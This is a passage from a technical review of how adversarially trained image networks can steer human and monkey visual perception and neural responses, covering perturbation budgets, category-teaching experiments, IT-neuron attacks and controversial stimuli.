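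Two further tests measured how precisely the guide could control people's choices. In one, the targets were nine new animals, including koalas, lobsters and zebras. The guide had no output for these classes as a group, so the program averaged the network's activity patterns over 60 photographs of each animal, then perturbed the starting image to bring its activity pattern closer to that average. This worked, but less well on average than with the original nine classes. In the other test, the program aimed for a mixture of two classes, such as a frog and a bird, and a perfect result would have split people's answers evenly between them. The guide often combined features of both animals in one picture, but mixtures of three were much harder to produce within the same budget.

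### Longer looks and a sibling network

The 2018 perturbations seemed to lose most of their influence when people took their time. Gaziv and colleagues showed people disruption images with a budget of 20 for between 17 and 800 milliseconds. According to the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the published version of their study, the disruption rate hardly changed between 100 and 800 milliseconds, and shorter exposures increased it modestly or not at all.

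Elsayed and colleagues had left open whether people with enough time are fundamentally robust or are vulnerable to different perturbations. The new result suggests that they are vulnerable to different perturbations, at least for large ℓ2 budgets. The 800 milliseconds of viewing gave feedback within the visual system ample time to act and let people move their eyes at least once or twice. However, viewing time was still limited, and people could not return to a picture that looked odd.

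People were still less sensitive than networks. For a fair comparison, the test network was a sibling of the guide, with the same design and training but a different random starting point. People needed about twice as much perturbation as the sibling did for the same share of their answers to change.

A factor of two is small compared with the gap for the standard guide, whose perturbations severely disrupted its sibling but barely affected people. The comparison is also demanding for people, because two sibling networks have far more in common with each other than either has with a human visual system. A robust network of a different design might have been a better comparison, and the gap might have been smaller. The main experiments used only ResNet50 and mostly ℓ2 budgets, so they don't show how much the factor of two depends on those choices.

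In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out that perturbations could transfer from adversarially trained networks to people even if the two see only partly alike, so the close match may not mean that these networks see as people do. They also find that robust networks still misjudge many images that people classify consistently. Gaziv and colleagues avoid claiming that the brain acquires its robustness through anything like adversarial training.

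### Whether a budget of 30 is small

The main argument for calling these perturbations small is that people tolerate random noise well. People misclassified 13.4% of photographs with noise at a budget of 30 and 11.6% of clean photographs, a difference well within the margin of error.

Noise is a weak standard of comparison, for a geometrical reason. An image with 150,528 values can change in 150,528 independent directions, and random noise spreads itself over all of them. Its typical component along any one direction is its total size divided by the square root of that number:

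30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.08.

If moving a particular picture of a frog in one direction turns it into a dog, noise with a norm of 30 moves the picture about 0.08 in that direction. A perturbation aimed that way moves it the full 30, almost 400 times as far. People's tolerance of noise is therefore very weak evidence of how they should respond to a designed perturbation of the same norm.

It is more informative to ask what someone could paint with this budget. The squared changes may add up to 30² = 900. If every affected colour value shifts by a quarter of the full range from black to white, the budget covers n pixels, where

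3 × n × 0.25² = 900, so n = 4,800.

That is a square of 69 by 69 pixels, or almost a tenth of the picture. A skilled retoucher could greatly alter an animal's face in that space. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that even smaller perturbations can change the object in a picture. They replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22. Random noise of the same norm was imperceptible in both photographs.

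A budget of 30 is therefore a small fraction of the distance between two photographs, but there is little reason to think the change looks small. The experiment did not test this directly by asking participants whether the images looked altered. The results at lower budgets are more surprising. At a budget of 9, where the best guide first pushed the target's share of answers past 10%, the same quarter-range shift would cover a square of only about 21 by 21 pixels, less than 1% of the picture. The effect at that budget is much weaker, but it is harder to attribute to extensive changes to the image.

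### Fooling the viewer or changing the picture

Suppose a photograph of a frog is perturbed, and people who view it without time pressure say it shows a dog. One can say either that the perturbation fooled them or that the picture now shows a dog and they described it correctly.

Elsayed and colleagues had faced this problem in 2018, when they discussed whether they had "actually fooled human observers". They insisted that an adversarial image must cause a mistake, and that a mistake cannot simply mean disagreement with human judgment, because then no person could ever be fooled. Some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, have a correct answer that doesn't depend on human judgment. A perturbed photograph has no such answer because it no longer records a real scene. They therefore assumed that the clean photograph's label remained correct, reasoning that their perturbations were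 too small to change the class a person would choose with no time limit.

Under this assumption, the answers of unhurried viewers were the standard for judging those of hurried viewers. This worked for flashed images because people with enough time generally still named the original object, so when hurried viewers named something else more often, those answers could count as mistakes. It cannot work when unhurried people change their answers too. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledged that anyone hoping to fool people without a time limit would need a better source of truth than human labelling.

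Tramèr and colleagues give the problem a precise form. They imagine a labelling oracle O that assigns every image its true class, or no class if the image shows nothing recognisable. In practice, the oracle is a group of people. A classifier f can then fail on a perturbed image x* in two ways:

- excessive sensitivity: f(x*) ≠ f(x), although O(x*) = O(x)
- excessive invariance: f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) is a new class.

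If f is a person and people also serve as the oracle O, then f and O are the same and neither failure can occur. By this definition, the people who saw a dog were right, and a classifier that still answered "frog" would be wrong.

The team demonstrated the second kind of failure with handwritten digits. They used a network mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate on a standard test set, even if every pixel changed by up to 40% of the brightness range. One researcher then edited 50 digits by hand within that limit so that they looked like other digits. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of the human evaluators agreed on a new digit. The network's label matched the evaluators' label on only 12% of the edited images, mostly because the network kept the original label. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it was based on the assumption that no change within the limit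 could alter the digit.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the same assumption on a standard benchmark in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network, a leading one at the time, correctly classified 73.71% of 10,000 small photographs under attack at an ℓ∞ limit of 8 levels. Three people and GPT-4 then tried to classify the 2,629 images it misclassified. The researchers judged 727 of these "invalid", meaning the image no longer clearly showed its labelled class. In 39% of the invalid images, or nearly 3% of the whole test set, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, while the rest of the invalid images were ambiguous.

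Bartoldson and colleagues recommend removing invalid images from the benchmark, since no classifier with human-level vision could score 100% on it. Removing them raised their own network's score to 79.49%. The exact number of invalid images is uncertain because all three human raters belonged to the research team and the photographs measured only 32 × 32 pixels. Still, the result shows that attacks can produce invalid images within a perturbation budget that researchers routinely describe as imperceptible. In a caption, Bartoldson and colleagues present these images as evidence of "brittleness in human visual perception", but in the main text of the same paper they blame the attack for producing images that no longer fit their labels.

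A person's answer can only be called an error against a standard independent of that answer. Participants had to say which category best described the image, so someone who sees a dog in a well-retouched photograph of a frog and answers "dog" has followed the instructions correctly. They would be wrong about the picture's history only if they also concluded that a dog had stood in front of the camera. This mistake matters when a photograph serves as evidence, but retouching software has always been able to cause it.

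For vision science, a better standard for error is the same viewer's judgement under better conditions. If someone calls a flashed picture a dog but, after looking at it for a minute, says it is a frog with odd markings, their first answer was a mistake by their own judgement. Many of the wrong answers to the photographs flashed in the 2018 study would probably count as mistakes by this standard. The answers to the images that Gaziv and colleagues made with adversarially trained networks probably would not, because viewing time made little difference, though only a test with unlimited time and a larger picture could settle this.

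Inconsistent answers would also be a sign of error. If people judged that the original and perturbed photographs showed the same animal when shown them side by side, but gave them different names when shown each alone, at least one of those answers would be wrong. The experimenter could tell this without knowing the true class. Gaziv and colleagues did not include such a comparison.

On present evidence, these perturbations are better described as changing what the pictures show than as fooling people. This weakens the parallel with the panda that a network labels "gibbon", where the perturbation changes the network's answer but leaves intact everything people use to recognise a panda. Nobody has found a perturbation that makes unhurried people confidently choose a new class while another competent judge can still plainly see the original animal.

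Despite this objection, the finding is good evidence that the adversarially trained network has learned visual features that people also use, whether or not anyone was deceived. A human retoucher can turn a frog into a dog because the retoucher knows what dogs look like to people, but the program had only a network's gradient to follow. Following the standard network's gradient produced changes that people ignored, while following the adversarially trained network's gradient produced changes that people read as the intended animal, even though the photographs came from neither the network nor the researchers.

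### Enhancing images to teach people categories

The same method can also push a photograph toward its own class. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, including Gaziv and DiCarlo, 2024) used an adversarially trained ResNet50 to raise the score of the correct class. In the first test, 62 people sorted animal photographs into 16 classes after seeing each for 17 milliseconds. Their accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% on those enhanced with an ℓ2 budget of 20. Three conventional methods of improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect, although they changed the pixels more.

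The score also predicted which unaltered photographs people would find difficult. The researchers used it both to select and to enhance photographs in a course that taught people unfamiliar categories. Early in the course, learners saw photographs that the network scored as easy, enhanced with a budget of 8. The researchers then allowed harder photographs and halved the enhancement from block to block, and they used ordinary photographs in the last two of the eight blocks. After 128 training trials with feedback, everyone took a 40-trial test on new, unaltered photographs chosen at random.

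The courses covered four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, and two kinds of colon tissue seen under a microscope. Participants learned most of the categories under random Greek names so that they could not get clues from the real ones. Each version of a course had roughly 30 learners, with about 60 in some control groups. The table shows the average test accuracy for the two courses in which the researchers also tested parts of the method separately. Chance accuracy is 25% in both.

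| Training photographs | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, in random order | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, with the enhancement fading | 58% | 45% |
| The same, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Easy ones first, not enhanced | 49% | 44% |
| The same, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Full method: enhanced, easy ones first | 60% | 47% |

Talbot and colleagues report that accuracy above chance rose by 33% to 72% across the three courses. The largest gain, for skin lesions, was nine percentage points. Learners also finished the course 20% to 23% sooner.

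The full method was not significantly better than fading enhancement alone, or than a shuffled selection of easy photographs. A teacher could therefore get much of the benefit by choosing easy photographs, without altering any. The fading enhancement result is the most interesting scientifically because those learners saw the same random mixture of easy and hard photographs as the control group, so their better performance on unaltered photographs came from the perturbations.

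Forced choices about perturbed pictures cannot provide this kind of evidence. If the network had exaggerated a feature peculiar to it, learners would have acquired a useless rule and done worse on the test. In one moth species, the enhancement enlarged a characteristic spot on each wing, which learners could look for in ordinary photographs. The enhancement might also have removed distractions, as when it blurred the buffalo behind an antelope.

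Enhancement can also mislead. With large perturbation budgets, pictures of harmless moles tended to become smooth, uniform blobs, which makes the contrast with melanoma obvious but hides how varied real moles are. The skin photographs also came mostly from people with pale skin, and the researchers warn that a network trained on them could pass this bias on to students. They consider the method a proof of concept, not yet suitable for training doctors.

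### Images on which viewers disagree

All of these results are averages over people, but a picture halfway between two classes may look like one class to some viewers and the other to the rest. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to make such pictures and predict which class each viewer would see. They worked mainly with handwritten digits. They used ordinary classifiers, rather than adversarially trained ones, to guide the images, and a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to keep them looking like handwriting. The images were new, so no pixel budget limited how much they could differ from an original.

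The program steered the generator toward the boundary between two digits in one of two ways. It could look for an image to which a single classifier gave equal probabilities of being, say, a 3 and a 7. Or it could use two classifiers and minimise

−log P₁(3 | x) − log P₂(7 | x),

which is low only when one classifier is confident of a 3 and the other of a 7. A further network, trained on people's judgements of whether an image was a digit at all, helped to weed out scribbles.

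Wei and colleagues recruited 400 people to name the digits with no time limit. They excluded 154 for poor accuracy on check trials, which left 246 people, 116,715 answers and 19,943 images. For roughly 80% of the images, at least four fifths of the answers fell on the two intended digits, though often nearly all fell on one of the two. Some pairs were much easier to confuse than others. More than 35% of the images between 1 and 7 divided people as intended, compared with fewer than 3% of those between 1 and 8.

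These success rates depend on only about six answers per image. An image counted as dividing people if at least 10% chose each of the two digits. Five votes for "1" and one for "7" would qualify, so a single mistake could make an ordinary image count as a success. The check trials offered limited protection, since people could get 30% of them wrong and stay in the study. However, random mistakes would usually land on a third digit, so they cannot account for most of the divided images.

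The researchers next trained classifiers to predict participants' answers. Training on the whole group's data improved accuracy on these images by about 20%, and further training on one person's answers added about 5% for that person. Individual training helped for 241 of the 246 participants, mostly on images on which participants disagreed. People evidently differ in consistent ways, though the differences are much smaller than what they have in common.

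A final experiment used these individual models to make pairs of people see different digits in the same image. Eighteen participants each named about 500 digits, and the program adapted a classifier to each of them. For every pair, it then made about 180 images intended to look like one digit to one person and another digit to the other. The two people chose different digits from the intended two about 3 percentage points more often than on the earlier images. When they did, each person chose the digit intended for them about 12 points more often than before.

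Both improvements were statistically reliable, but the first was small, and neither shows that the two people saw different things. Someone who tends to answer "7" whenever a stroke is unclear would produce the same data as someone to whom the stroke looks like a 7, and the individual models could learn either pattern. Asking people to rate how much each image resembles each of the two digits would help separate differences in what they see from differences in how they tend to answer.

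Wei and colleagues repeated the first parts of the study with pictures of the nine animal categories that Gaziv and colleagues used. Group training improved predictions by about 4% and individual training by about 2% more. The experiment that steered pairs of people toward different answers used only digits, which leave more room for personal conventions than photographs do, because people learn to write a 1 or a 7 in different ways.

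## Adversarial sensitivity in the visual cortex

People's answers can show that a perturbation had an effect, but not where in the visual system the effect arose. Electrodes can help locate it, and researchers have used them in monkeys to record from IT cortex, where many neurons respond more strongly to some kinds of object than to others. An attack on a neuron works like an attack on a classifier, except that the attacker tries to change a firing rate instead of a class probability. The attacker can't access a real neuron's gradient, just as they can't access a whole person's, so they first need a model of the neuron.

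Researchers usually model a neuron's response as a weighted sum of the activity in one of the later layers of a network trained on photographs. They fit the weights so that the sum predicts the neuron's recorded responses to a set of pictures. The gradient of that prediction indicates how to change each pixel to raise or lower the predicted response.

### Six days of attacks on IT neurons

Chong Guo and colleagues, most of them at MIT, carried out such an attack in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*. They recorded from 21 sites in IT cortex, each of which picked up spikes from several neighbouring neurons. Their starting model was an adversarially trained ResNet50, the kind of network that had matched IT best in preliminary tests. They connected it to 21 outputs, one per site, with random weights, so the first day's perturbations contained no information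 about these particular neurons. The experiment then ran in a daily cycle:

1. Take new ImageNet photographs. For each site, use the model to compute one perturbation that should raise the response and one that should lower it, and keep the one with the larger predicted effect.
2. Show a monkey the clean and perturbed images in random order for 100 milliseconds each, and count the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each image appears.
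3. Refit the whole model to the recorded responses, including those to the perturbed images.
4. Start again the next day with the improved model.

The third step resembles adversarial training, because it corrects the model wherever a perturbation failed to have the predicted effect. The cycle ran for six days. Between the second day and the sixth, the response change the team achieved with an ℓ2 budget of 1 grew 2.7-fold. The team showed the clean and perturbed versions of an image 25 minutes apart on average, so the neurons' adaptation to a repeated picture is unlikely to explain the changes.

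To compare neurons with network units, Guo and colleagues used a normalized sensitivity,

s_i(ε) = (1/σ_i) × average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |r_i(x) − r_i(x + δ)| ],

where r_i(x) is the response of site i to image x, and σ_i is the standard deviation of that site's responses over many clean images. Dividing by σ_i removes the units, so spikes per second become comparable with the arbitrary numbers inside a network. A sensitivity of 1 means that the worst perturbation found typically moves the response by one standard deviation.

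The team compared the IT sites with units in the last layer before a network's classification stage. Units in a standard ResNet50 were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites, as most researchers would have expected, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The perturbations affected all the sites, and responses changed more as the perturbation budget rose from 1 to 10. Random noise and blends with other photographs had much smaller effects, which helps explain why neuroscientists had not noticed this sensitivity before.

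Like the estimates of human sensitivity, the figure for IT is a lower bound, because the team could test only perturbations generated with an imperfect model of the neurons. For the networks, they had exact gradients and kept the best of 100 attacks. A more accurate model would probably have found stronger perturbations and widened the gap between IT and the robust networks.

The averaging was also conservative. Firing rates vary even when the same picture is shown twice, so the absolute difference between two measured responses is usually above zero even if the perturbation does nothing. The team therefore counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's model had predicted and negative if it didn't, so wrong predictions could only lower the estimate.

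Even with these precautions, σ_i may not be the right measure of a unit's normal range. A unit that seldom responds to ordinary photographs has a small σ_i, so a given change in its response counts for more. A different measure might reverse the slight difference between IT and the robust networks, but is unlikely to reverse the tenfold difference between IT and the standard network. The sites also came from a single monkey.

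### Reversing a neuron's preference

Small changes to an image can remove the difference in response that seems to let a site distinguish two categories. Guo and colleagues identified the most and least preferred ImageNet categories of 17 sites, then perturbed photographs from the least preferred category to raise the response. One site normally responded most to pressure gauges, but it could respond just as strongly to a slightly altered photograph of a dog.

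The text of the paper gives the average budget needed to match the preferred category as slightly over 2.5, but a figure caption gives 4.0 as the average and 2.5 for the example site. Both values are small, since turning one pixel from black to white takes an ℓ2 budget of √3, or about 1.7, and turning two takes √6, or about 2.4. With a budget of 10, the perturbed photographs drove the sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. These photographs usually did not look like the preferred category.

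People were near chance at telling perturbed images from clean ones at a budget of 1, but the perturbations that reversed neurons' preferences had larger budgets. These results therefore do not show that invisible changes can reverse a neuron's preference.

### Whether fragile neurons imply fragile perception

Guo and colleagues suggest two explanations for why primate vision seems robust even though its individual neurons are sensitive to tiny changes. Object recognition may be less robust than it seems, and experimenters may not yet have found the perturbations that disrupt it. Alternatively, the IT population as a whole, or a later brain area that reads its activity, may correct the errors.

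Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, deny that there is a paradox. They say it arises only if one assumes that IT represents object categories sparsely, with a few neurons responsible for each. If the monkey still recognised the dog, then a neuron that responded as if the dog were a pressure gauge evidently did not determine what the animal saw. They argue that robust individual neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust visual system.

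Lonnqvist and colleagues say they assume the monkey was not fooled, and the argument depends on that assumption. The monkey only had to keep its eyes on a point, and nobody tested what it recognised. But the logical objection holds whether or not the monkey was fooled, because measuring neurons one at a time cannot show how the brain combines their signals.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a later area averages the responses of N neurons. Over clean images, the responses vary independently, each with standard deviation σ, so the average has a standard deviation of σ/√N. Suppose also that each neuron's gradient has length g and that the gradients are at right angles to one another. A perturbation of size ε aimed at one neuron changes its response by εg and the average by only εg/N. Relative to the average's own spread, the change is

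(εg/N) ÷ (σ/√N) = (1/√N) × (εg/σ).

With 1,000 neurons, this is about 3% of the effect on the single neuron, which is εg/σ. Perception could easily ignore it. But an attacker could aim at the average instead. Its gradient has length g/√N, so the relative change becomes

(εg/√N) ÷ (σ/√N) = εg/σ,

exactly as large as for one neuron. Averaging therefore protects against attacks on individual neurons without protecting against an attack on the average itself. The brain presumably does something more sophisticated, and it could rely on combinations of neurons that distinguish objects well but respond little to small perturbations. The recordings do not show whether it does. Even if the monkey had recognised every perturbed dog, this would only have shown that attacks on single sites leave recognition intact.

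*Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) measured the effects of the same images on neurons and on people. The researchers fitted a network to 22 face-selective neurons and altered human faces until the predicted pattern of activity matched that for monkey faces. The changes were large and visible, with ℓ2 sizes of up to about 43. At the highest level of change, a classifier applied to neural activity recorded from two monkeys labelled about 19% of these human faces as monkey faces, while people who had at least a second to look did so 64% of the time.

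Attacks computed from 14 standard networks had almost no effect on either the neurons or the people. Images that produced larger shifts in the neurons also tended to change people's answers more often. Yuan and colleagues also report that changes over 100 times smaller fooled networks, but they measured size by the mean squared change. Taking square roots to get ℓ2 terms reduces the gap to between 11 and 19 times for their human and monkey faces. They acknowledge that even this comparison favours people, because attacks on networks are much easier to optimise.

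These results suggest that perturbations aimed at a population of IT neurons can alter perception, at least when they are large. The results do not show that the recorded neurons caused the change, since the images affected the whole visual system. Electrical stimulation gives more direct evidence of causation. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), researchers used a model to choose where to stimulate the high-level visual cortex of two macaques, and the stimulation changed the animals' choices in a recognition task.

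### Changing some neurons and sparing others

The attacks of 2022 tried to move one site as far as possible and placed no limit on what happened to the others. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to produce a chosen pattern of change across a small population, typically about ten sites. They treated the population's activity as a point in a space with one axis per site. A perturbation moves that point by

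Δ = r(x + δ) − r(x).

The unit vector u is the direction in which the experimenter wants to move the sites' activity. For instance, the goal could be to raise the activity of one site while leaving the others unchanged. The intended effect is Δ · u, and the side effect is the part of Δ at right angles to u. The team scaled both effects by the sites' normal variation and adjusted the side effect for the number of sites to make the two comparable.

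The researchers ran six two-day experiments with three monkeys. On the first day, a monkey saw at least 10,000 natural photographs. Overnight, the researchers fitted an adversarially trained ResNet50 to the monkey's neural responses. The program then perturbed new photographs to maximise the intended effect while keeping the predicted side effect small. On the second day, the monkey saw the clean and perturbed versions, typically 40 times each.

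In one experiment, the researchers targeted three of seven neural sites in turn and raised their average responses by 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations. The first site fired 54 to 294 spikes per second for clean photographs and averaged 514 for perturbed ones. The responses of untargeted sites usually changed little. The researchers also spelled "MIT" in a chart of the sites' activity, using a separate perturbation for each column of the letters.

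Across four experiments with more complex patterns, the intended effect averaged 2.7 standard deviations and was 2.6 times the side effect. Averaging over images raised this ratio to 4.9, because the side effects differed between images and partly cancelled. In three of the four experiments, the researchers deliberately included the eight directions that the model predicted would be easiest, along with the two hardest, so a randomly chosen direction might give a weaker result.

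The model overestimated the intended effect and underestimated the side effects. Some of this error probably came from fitting the model. When Gaziv and colleagues replaced the monkey's neurons with simulated ones taken from the network itself, the ratio of intended to side effects was still only a fifth of what the fitted model predicted. Even a network with the right features can therefore mispredict how particular neurons respond.

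The perturbations looked nearly imperceptible to the researchers, who suggest that many different states of IT may produce much the same perception. This would fit the view of Lonnqvist and colleagues, and the calculation above shows one way it could happen. But nobody tested what monkeys or people saw in these images. The recorded sites were also a tiny sample of IT's roughly 10 million neurons, so a perturbation that spared six recorded neighbours may have changed many unrecorded neurons.

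### Predictions about human brain areas

Researchers can rarely implant electrodes in people, so most work on the human visual cortex uses functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow in small cubes of tissue called voxels. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) examines three areas, which respond most strongly to faces, bodies and scenes respectively. The researchers fitted networks to existing scans of four people who had viewed 1,000 unaltered photographs three times each. They then perturbed photographs and computed how the networks' predictions changed.

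The results describe models of the human brain, because nobody was scanned while looking at the perturbed images. McNeal and Ratan Murty list this among the study's limitations. The only new human data came from a pilot experiment, which indicated that people could not detect perturbations with an ℓ2 budget of 5.

Models that predicted the scans about equally well for ordinary photographs differed greatly in their sensitivity to perturbations. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, a conference abstract on the project, reports a normalised variance of 0.002 for the models' accuracy and 0.025 for their robustness. Perturbations computed from one standard network also had little effect on the predictions of another. The models therefore cannot all be right about how the brain would respond to such changes.

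With larger budgets, perturbations from adversarially trained networks transferred better and looked more meaningful. Those aimed at the face area added or removed facial features, and those meant to excite the scene area turned people into parts of the background. McNeal and Ratan Murty take this as evidence that robust networks better capture what these areas respond to.

Their case against the standard models is weaker where it relies only on instability. They reason that an imperceptible perturbation should leave the brain's response roughly unchanged, but acknowledge that its effect on voxels is unknown. The monkey recordings give some reason to doubt this assumption, because IT sites responded to perturbations that people could barely detect. However, a voxel contains a vast number of neurons, and changes in individual neurons may largely cancel out. Scanning people while they view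 the images would show whether voxel responses change.

In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019) had earlier scanned 14 people looking at 48 pictures, both clean and altered so that a network called them all "gibbon". The alterations were made using a standard network and did not target any brain area. Participants pressed a button whenever two successive pictures were both animate or both inanimate. They were 97.5% accurate on clean pictures, and 97.7% and 96.6% on those altered by two kinds of attack.

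The scans showed small differences in brain activity between the conditions, and Han and colleagues propose that the brain registers the perturbation at an early stage and corrects for it later. This is possible, but the task, like naming an object, was too easy to reveal a subtle influence on perception. Each condition also had its own scanning runs, so differences between runs may have contributed to the result.

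### Models that predict neurons but cannot control them

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues at Harvard (2025) tested in monkeys whether adversarially trained networks are better models of neurons. They fitted a standard ResNet50 and an adversarially trained version to neural responses in face-selective areas of IT. The two models predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each model to turn each of ten photographs into a series of 11 images designed to raise a recording site's response from low to high in regular steps.

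For the five most reliable sites in the first monkey, the correlation between intended and measured responses averaged 0.86 with the robust network and 0.47 with the standard one. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.71 and 0.31. The robust network's images emphasised the contours of faces, while the standard network's relied more on textures such as hair and fur. Prince and colleagues also made images for which one model predicted a strong response and the other a weak one, and only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

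Five sites per monkey and one pair of networks are a narrow basis for a general claim. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger version of the experiment with five macaques, ten networks and recordings from IT and two earlier visual areas. Adversarially trained networks of two designs again produced the images that controlled neurons most reliably. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by the Harvard group for the same conclusion that robust networks control neurons more strongly than standard ones.

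*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why good predictions do not guarantee control. A fitted model predicts a neuron's response as w · x, where x lists the image's features and w their weights. To raise the response, the attacker changes the image to move x in the direction of w. A wrong weight on a feature that hardly varies among natural photographs does little harm to the predictions but can send the attack in the wrong direction.

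Suppose a neuron responds only to a shape feature with a variance of 1. The model correctly gives that feature a weight of 1, but wrongly gives a weight of 3 to a fine texture with a variance of 0.01. If the two features vary independently, the texture adds only 3² × 0.01 = 0.09 to the variance of the model's predictions, which still correlate at 0.96 with the neuron's responses. But when the image is changed along the model's weights, (1, 3), nine tenths of the squared change goes into the texture. The neuron's response rises by only 1/√10, or 32%, of what it would if a change of the same size were made to the shape feature alone.

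The theory also accounts for Wang and colleagues' finding that some models cannot control neurons with their own images but can still predict which images from other models will succeed. The successful images stay closer to the normal variation of natural photographs, where the misplaced weights have little effect.

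## Images on which people and robust networks disagree

Adversarially trained networks can steer what people see and how monkey neurons fire, which suggests that these networks share many visual features with primates. They could still draw category boundaries in different places than people do. When Gaziv and colleagues changed a picture of a frog to look like a dog, their program pushed it as far toward "dog" as the limit on the size of the change allowed. An image deep inside the region that a network labels "dog" may also lie inside the region that people label "dog", even if the boundaries of the two regions run in quite different directions.

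Perturbations designed to fool a network can transfer strongly to people even if the people and the network disagree on many images. Suppose a person and a network each separate dogs from frogs with a flat boundary, and the two boundaries cross at an angle of 60 degrees. A perturbation aimed straight across the network's boundary approaches the person's boundary at half the rate, because cos 60° is 0.5. If the picture starts equally far from both boundaries, changing the person's answer takes twice as much perturbation as changing the network's. Gaziv and colleagues found about the same gap between people and a sibling of their guide network. Yet if images were spread evenly in all directions around the crossing point, the person and the network would disagree on 60/180 of them, or a third. Real boundaries are curved, and the angle in this example is invented.

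Ordinary photographs are poorly suited to revealing disagreements between people and networks. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image. This works because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Such a network would agree with people on nearly every photograph without using the animals' appearance. To expose the difference, researchers have to search for images that people and the network classify differently.

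### Making two models disagree

Golan and colleagues' method sets two models against each other. A program starts with random noise and changes it until model A confidently detects one class, a, and model B confidently detects another, b. The score that it raises is

min { P_A(a | x), 1 − P_A(b | x), P_B(b | x), 1 − P_B(a | x) },

which is high only if each model detects its own class and rejects the other. The result is a controversial stimulus. People then judge the image, and their answer counts against at least one of the models, since it cannot match both.

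This avoids having to decide whether a perturbation has fooled viewers or changed what the picture shows. The models' answers conflict, so at least one is wrong however one defines the right answer.

In Golan and colleagues' first experiment, 30 people saw 720 controversial images made from pairs of nine digit-reading models, along with 100 ordinary digits. They rated how likely it was that each of the ten digits was present, and could rate every digit zero. People usually saw no digit in images made from two standard classifiers, which counted against both models. When one of the two models was a network adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget, traces of a digit appeared, and people tended to read the digit that the robust network had detected. A generative model, which learns what each digit looks like and picks the one most likely to have produced the image, best predicted people's ratings.

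A second experiment, with 60 people and small colour photographs, gave a similar ranking. A hybrid of a generative model and a classifier came first, and two adversarially trained networks came next. On the controversial images alone, the hybrid had no significant advantage over those two networks, but on ordinary photographs a standard network predicted people's ratings best. No model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

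These results favour adversarial training over standard training, but they don't show how closely robust networks match people. In comparisons between two robust networks, the images were often unrecognisable, much like the fooling images Zhou and Firestone used. Reznik and colleagues consider such images a less direct test of category boundaries, because a classifier is trained to distinguish dogs from frogs, not dogs from meaningless patterns. They therefore looked for disagreements about images that contain something like an object.

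### Four robust networks and 60 people

Reznik and colleagues chose four adversarially trained networks that perform well on standard robustness tests. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional, while ViT-B and Swin-L use self-attention. For two of these networks, f and g, and two classes, A and B, the program looked for an image x that would

minimize −log f(A | x) − log g(B | x).

A low total means that both networks are confident but disagree, as with the similar objective that Wei and colleagues used for handwritten digits.

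The program could change the pictures only through 130 numbers fed to BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. Of these, 128 determined details of the picture and two set the mixture of classes A and B. For up to 500 rounds, an evolutionary algorithm tried 22 combinations, scored the resulting pictures with both networks, and moved toward the better ones. The program also limited the overall size of the 128 numbers to about what was typical in the generator's training. The pictures could look strange, but they all contained object-like forms.

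The eight classes were four animals and four vehicles, including golden retriever, lion, race car and container ship. They form 56 ordered pairs, and the four networks form six pairs. For each combination of class pair and network pair, the team kept the three most controversial images, for a total of 1,008 (6 × 56 × 3). Disagreements were easy to find, as eight runs of the search per combination supplied 991 of the images and a few extra runs supplied the rest.

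Sixty people recruited online each judged 168 images, and every image received ten judgements. Participants saw each image with the two class labels but did not know that the labels were the answers of two networks. They chose a label, with no time limit, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

| Predictor of a participant's choice | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | made using that network | 48.6% to 51.3% |
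| Majority of the other nine participants | the same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | made using two of the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks, on average | all | 67.3% |
| One other participant, on average | all | 81.3% |

None of the four networks predicted people's choices significantly better or worse than a coin flip on the images made to target them. Human indecision does not explain this, because the networks still matched people only 45% to 55% of the time when all ten participants chose the same label. The results were similar for choices that people called certain.

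### Whether the design forced chance agreement

Part of this result follows from how the images were made. The two networks used to make each image give opposite answers to it, so any human choice matches one and contradicts the other. Each network was also used for the same number of images. Average agreement across the four networks must therefore be 50% whatever people choose, and the measured values do average 50.0%.

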